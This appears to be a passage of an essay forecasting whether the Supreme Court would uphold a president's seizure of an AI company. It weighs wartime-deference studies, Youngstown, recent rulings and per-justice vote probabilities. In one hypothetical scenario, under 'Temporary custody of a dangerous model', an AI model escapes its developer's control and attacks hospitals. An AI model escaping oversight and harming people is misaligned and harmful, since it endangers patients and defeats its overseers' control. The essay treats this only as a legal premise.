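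Martin, Quinn and Ruger explain that odd combination in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decisionmaking*. The model was better at predicting the five most conservative justices, including Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case. A case about the seizure of an AI company would also depend on a few Republican appointees, so this seems like the right strength for predicting it.

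But the model had an easy Court to learn from, because the same nine justices had sat together since 1994 and had decided hundreds of ordinary cases. A later model, tested on rulings from 1816 to 2015, correctly predicted about 70 percent of outcomes. Over the last hundred years of that period, it did only about five percentage points better than a simple baseline.

A model of this kind could easily mislead in a seizure case. The Court usually takes a case because some justices think the lower court got it wrong, so the side that appeals tends to win. If the company won below and the government appealed, the model would therefore raise the government's predicted odds. But the justices would take a case about the seizure of a leading AI developer no matter who had won below, so the usual pattern would be weak evidence of how they would rule.

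Language models haven't yet solved the problem of predicting justices' votes. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) tests whether models can predict a justice's answer from the facts and the legal question, in some versions with a profile built from the justice's earlier opinions. The prompt tells the model not to use the actual outcome, but a model trained on text about the ruling may not be able to ignore it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 40 models how they would vote in 1,749 Supreme Court cases. The models' votes clustered more tightly than the justices' did, and most models agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates. These results measure the models' own leanings, not their ability to predict Justice Barrett's vote.

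The newsletter Legalytics made predictions about the tariff case, a major dispute about presidential power, before the argument and scored them afterward. Its core predictions held, but it had treated the actual vote count and Kavanaugh's position as secondary possibilities. In a case about an AI seizure, the result would probably also be easier to predict than how each justice would vote.

### What war does to the justices

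*The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, 2005) used six decades of civil rights and liberties cases to test whether judges give presidents more room in wartime, as many scholars believe. During wars and other international crises, the justices were substantially more likely to rule against people claiming rights in cases unrelated to the war, but the study found no such effect in the cases most directly related to it.

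They suggest that in war cases the justices ask whether the elected branches have kept each other in check, instead of weighing liberty against security. This is conjecture, but it fits the 1952 decision well. That approach would help the company, whose main complaint is that Congress never approved the seizure.

*Voting For The President* (Howell and Ahmed, 2012) looked more directly at presidential power. Howell and Ahmed collected about 2,200 cases from 1933 to 2007 in which the federal government, a cabinet member or the president was a party, including the steel case. To find the disputes that mattered most to presidents, they picked out those the Solicitor General argued in person, a little under 13 percent of the total. They then compared how the same justices voted in war and in peace.

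In those cases, justices were about 15 percentage points more likely to side with the government in wartime than in peacetime if the dispute was about a statute. War made no detectable difference if the dispute was about the Constitution. Howell and Ahmed think this supports scholars who argue that judges in wartime look to Congress for guidance and cover, and avoid writing permanent new powers into the Constitution.

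A seizure without a statute raises a constitutional question, so on this evidence the Court might not uphold it even during a war. But the estimate for constitutional cases, seven points against the government, has a standard error of nine, so the data are also compatible with a shift of about ten points in a president's favor. The study also can't show what the justices would do about a technology race, because it counts only actual wars, from World War II to Iraq.

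### A Court that rules against presidents

Presidents used to win more often at the Supreme Court. The law professor Eric Posner, in *The decline of supreme court deference to presidents*, puts their historical success rate at well over 60 percent. It reached nearly 80 percent under Ronald Reagan and fell to about 50 percent under Barack Obama. Posner and Lee Epstein rejected the explanation that presidents had been overreaching more. They thought that the Court itself might be overreaching, or that companies and other challengers might have hired better Supreme Court lawyers. Posner predicted that Trump would do even worse than Obama. Trump had done worse by the end of his first term, according to The Washington Post's *Trump has the worst record at the Supreme Court* (2020), even though the Court had become more Republican.

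Brown and Epstein (2023), in *Is the U.S. Supreme Court a Reliable Backstop*, found that the Roberts Court had ruled against presidents at a higher rate than any other Court since 1937. This did not reassure them very much, because they also found historic levels of partisan bias and of loyalty bias, the tendency of justices to favor the president who appointed them. Trump appointed Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett.

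Based on these success rates alone, the company would have about an even chance. The 95 percent forecast is higher because most of the cases behind those rates are nothing like a seizure. In Howell and Ahmed's collection, 32 percent of the cases concerned criminal procedure and 11 percent concerned federal taxes. Presidents have sometimes won when they acted without Congress or against it, as in *Dames & Moore*, *Zivotofsky* and *Slaughter*, but none of those wins let a president take over an American business.

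### What Trump won and lost in 2025–26

Fritze reports in *How the Supreme Court expanded Trump's power* that the Court decided 58 argued cases in the 2025–26 term. Of those, 25 were unanimous and 13 split the six Republican appointees from the three Democratic ones. If the justices split that way over an AI seizure, the President would win.

Trump's losses mostly did not follow party lines. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court expanded Trump's power* counts two wins and three losses for him on the regular docket, although the loss over the National Guard in Chicago was an interim order. It quotes Aziz Huq of the University of Chicago, who thinks the conservative justices support Trump when he extends the traditional Republican program and resist him when he departs from it. It also quotes Ilya Shapiro of the Manhattan Institute, who thinks they simply read legal texts closely, and that Trump lost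 when he tried to "take over competencies from Congress."

Both explanations predict that a seizure would fail. Nationalizing a company is hard to reconcile with free-market conservatism, and regulating or taking over an industry is Congress's job. Under Huq's theory, however, the company would have less protection if the Republican Party became more accepting of government ownership. A Republican administration has been buying shares in private companies since 2025, and justices who followed their party would eventually accept government ownership too.

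Leah Litman of the University of Michigan objects that the Court has already let Trump take over some of Congress's work. On the emergency docket, it allowed him to freeze $4 billion in foreign aid, although the Constitution gives Congress control of spending. This is the best counterexample from the term, but the Court ruled on technical grounds, and Trump was withholding federal money rather than taking anyone's property.

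In *Despite losses for Trump, Supreme Court enhanced presidential power* (2026), ABC News legal contributor Sarah Isgur said the term gave the president more control over his own branch but left him "less powerful against Congress."

### The birthright ruling

*Trump v. Barbara*, decided on 30 June 2026, is the closest recent test of whether the justices would let a president rewrite the law by executive order. Trump had signed an order denying automatic citizenship to children born in the United States if their mother was there unlawfully or temporarily and their father was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett and Jackson held that the order violated the Fourteenth Amendment. Kavanaugh thought the Constitution allowed such a policy but a federal statute forbade it, and Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch dissented (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down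 Trump's birthright citizenship executive order in landmark decision*).

The law review comment *Once More the Supreme Court Upholds Birthright Citizenship* stresses that the constitutional right survived by a single vote. For an AI company, the total of six votes against the President matters more, because the sixth came from Kavanaugh, who accepted the President's reading of the Constitution and still voted against him. Kavanaugh wrote that Congress could create exceptions to birthright citizenship but "has not yet done so." He could also say that Congress could authorize the President to seize AI developers but has not yet done so.

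Gorsuch's dissent is a small reason to doubt that he is a safe vote against presidential decrees. He agreed with Thomas that the amendment protects only children whose parents have made the country their permanent home. But the American Immigration Lawyers Association's *Settled Again* points out that he also doubted the order could lawfully apply to unauthorized immigrants who had settled in the United States. He disagreed with the majority about who is a citizen, and he did not say that a president may act without legal authority.

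*Barbara* therefore justifies only small changes to estimates based on the justices' earlier records. Gorsuch's chance of voting for the AI company falls from 92 to 90 percent, and Kavanaugh's rises from 80 to 82. Thomas's and Alito's dissents were expected, so their chances stay the same.

Roberts and Barrett are the only Republican appointees who voted against Trump on both tariffs and birthright citizenship. Together with the three Democratic appointees, they would be enough for the company to win. Barrett has drawn particular criticism. Vice President JD Vance called her birthright vote a "mistake," and one member of Congress called for her impeachment, according to Fritze. She presumably expected criticism and voted that way anyway.

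### A worked example

If we assume that Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson are certain to vote for the company, it needs at least two of the other six justices. The table gives each of those six a chance of voting for the company, first if the government can point only to a race with China, and then in a grave crisis. A grave crisis is an event that convinces most of the justices that the country is in immediate danger, such as a Chinese attack that shuts down part of the power grid. The last column is for readers who expect the justices to defer even more to the government. All the inputs are judgments.

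| Justice | Race only | Grave crisis | Grave crisis, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Gorsuch | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Barrett | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Kavanaugh | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Thomas | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Alito | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| **Chance the company wins** | **99.9%** | **83%** | **58%** |

The 83 percent is the chance that at least two of the six vote for the company. The chance that all six vote for the President is 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.45 × 0.65 × 0.75 × 0.85, or about 2.6 percent, and the chance that exactly one votes for the company is about 14.7 percent. Subtracting both from 100 percent leaves about 83 percent.

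The 99.9 percent figure is not credible because it treats the six votes as independent. The justices would read the same briefs and the same news, so whatever frightened Roberts would probably frighten Barrett too.

A simple way to allow for this is to give the grave crisis its own probability. If there is a 15 percent chance the justices decide the case in such a crisis, the company's overall chance of winning is 0.85 × 99.9 percent plus 0.15 × 83 percent, or about 97 percent. With the pessimistic inputs, it is about 94 percent.

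The 15 percent chance of a crisis may be too low, because presidents choose when to act. White House lawyers who expected to lose would advise against the seizure, and the President would be most likely to overrule or persuade them when the danger looked worst. So a seizure would probably come at a more frightening time than an average month of the AI race. Doubling the chance of a crisis to 30 percent gives a 95 percent chance that the limit would hold, or 87 percent with the pessimistic inputs. An overall forecast of 95 percent is reasonable, though 90 percent is also defensible.

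The forecast depends mainly on how likely a shared crisis is and how much it would move the justices in the same direction, because the company can lose any four of the six and still win. Whether Roberts belongs at 0.94 or 0.85 matters much less.

### Armed conflict with China

If American and Chinese forces were fighting and Congress had not authorized the war, the crisis columns would apply, and the company would have about an 80 percent chance of winning. Truman's lawyers also argued from a war, and they lost. The president could make a better argument than Truman if the models were running American weapons and the company threatened to switch them off. If the company kept supplying the military, the government could not use the war to explain why it needed to run the business.

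A declaration of war or an authorization of force would help the President much more. Either would show that Congress supported the use of force, and a declared war would also satisfy the main condition in § 4882, the law on arms plants. The President would then be defending his reading of a statute in wartime, the kind of case in which Howell and Ahmed found that presidents do better.

### A plausible statute

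The President's lawyers would almost certainly want a statute to rely on, even in peacetime. Suppose he placed a formal order under § 3816, the 1948 law on military supplies, and the company refused it. Reasonable chances of a vote for the company might be 75 percent for Roberts, 80 percent for Gorsuch, 65 percent for Barrett, 50 percent for Kavanaugh, 33 percent for Thomas and 30 percent for Alito. The Democratic appointees would no longer be certain votes for the company, because the law allows some seizures. If Sotomayor and Jackson are at 90 percent and Kagan is at 85 percent, these nine estimates together give the company an 88 percent chance of winning.

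That is probably too high, since all nine justices would be interpreting the same few sentences, and a reading that persuaded one could easily persuade three. About 80 percent seems fairer, assuming the President still wants the whole company, including its research. If he took only what he needed to fill the order, he might well be more likely to win than lose.

If a war lowered each justice's chance of ruling for the company by Howell and Ahmed's 15 points, the company's chance of winning would fall from 88 percent to 54. The government would probably lose with only a war or only a statute on its side, but it could win with both.

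### Temporary custody of a dangerous model

A president could also take much less. Suppose a model has escaped its developer's control and is attacking hospitals, and federal agents take custody of the servers for two weeks while engineers work out how to stop it. The government does not run the company or use the model. Judges would probably let the President keep the servers for the first few days.

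If the Court later ruled on the President's power, the company might have a 65 percent chance of winning. Burton's reservation about imminent attacks would matter much more here than in a race with China. Officials could also compare the seizure to firefighters pulling down a house to stop a fire from spreading, which the common law has long excused. But the Court might never decide the question, because the government could return the servers and argue that there was nothing left to decide. The company could reply that officials still had a copy of the weights. If they did, the comparison with firefighters would no longer work, because the government would be keeping what it took.

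### Approval or protest by Congress

If Congress passed a law approving the seizure, even weeks afterward, the President would be in Jackson's first category. The company's chance of getting its business back would fall to perhaps 10 percent, and its lawyers would turn to how much compensation the government still owed.

If Congress appropriated money to run the seized data centers, that would help the President's case, especially with Justice Barrett. A vote by a bare majority of one house to praise the seizure would help much less, because one house cannot make law.

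Protest from Congress would help the company only a little, because the company is already the strong favorite. The most valuable protest would be a bill that passed both houses but died by veto. It would have no legal force, but government lawyers would find it very hard to argue that Congress had quietly accepted the seizure. The company's chance of winning might rise from 95 to 97 percent. Silence should hardly hurt the company, since Congress also did nothing when Truman reported to it in 1952.

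### A new justice

The effect of a vacancy depends on who leaves. If Thomas or Alito retired, the President would lose one of his two most likely votes, and a loyal successor could do little more than restore it. Losing a Democratic appointee would matter more. If someone certain to vote for the President replaced Sotomayor, the company would need Kagan, Jackson and three of the six current Republican appointees. By the arithmetic in the table, it would still win 99 percent of the time in an ordinary race, but in a grave crisis its chance of winning would fall from 83 to 51 percent. With a 15 percent chance of such a crisis, its overall chance would be about 92 percent.

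An empty seat could also change the odds, because a 4-4 split would leave the lower court's ruling in place. The outcome could then depend on whether the company had sued in California or in Washington, D.C., where appeals judges have already deferred to the Pentagon in a case involving Anthropic.

### The case that the limit would fail

Some scholars think this analysis takes law too seriously. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule have argued that judges defer to the executive in emergencies, and that they should, because executive officials know more than judges and can act faster. Howell and Ahmed quote them as calling such deference "inevitable" during war. In a later book, *The Executive Unbound*, they argue that public opinion and elections restrain modern presidents far more than statutes or courts do.

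Michael Stokes Paulsen argues in *The Constitution of Necessity* that the Constitution itself contains a rule of self-preservation. He reasons that because the President swears to "preserve, protect and defend" it, he must be able to do what is necessary to keep the country alive, even if that means setting aside particular provisions. In Paulsen's view, the President is also the main judge of what is necessary. Paulsen relies heavily on Lincoln, who said that a surgeon may amputate a limb to save a life but should never give up a life to save a limb.

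Lincoln's example suits a president who has no time to consult Congress. Congress was not in session when the Civil War began, and he asked it to approve his measures when it met. The hypothetical president could ask Congress the same afternoon. If he doesn't ask because he expects members to refuse, his reason for acting alone is disagreement with Congress rather than necessity. In the steel case, Justice Jackson also rejected the general argument that necessity gives the president additional power.

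Posner and Vermeule are harder to answer because they describe how judges behave. The wartime studies partly support them. Howell and Ahmed found more deference, but not in constitutional cases, and Epstein and colleagues did not find it in the cases closest to the war. Posner's own figures on presidents' success rates show the Court becoming less deferential over several decades, but most of those rulings came in ordinary times, so they don't refute a theory about emergencies.

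*Youngstown* is the obvious counterexample, but skeptics point out that Truman was very unpopular by 1952, that the fighting in Korea had settled into a stalemate, and that much of the press attacked the seizure. Rehnquist, who was Justice Jackson's clerk at the time, later wrote that public opinion had a considerable influence on the Court. If he was right, the ruling shows that justices will stop a weak president but is less useful for predicting how they would treat a popular one.

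Possible public support is the best reason to give the President more than a 1 or 2 percent chance of winning. Many Americans distrust AI companies, and the public might welcome the seizure of one after a frightening incident. Truman never had that advantage. Justices have life tenure, so they can ignore public opinion more easily than members of Congress can, but they know they depend on the President's officials to carry out their orders.
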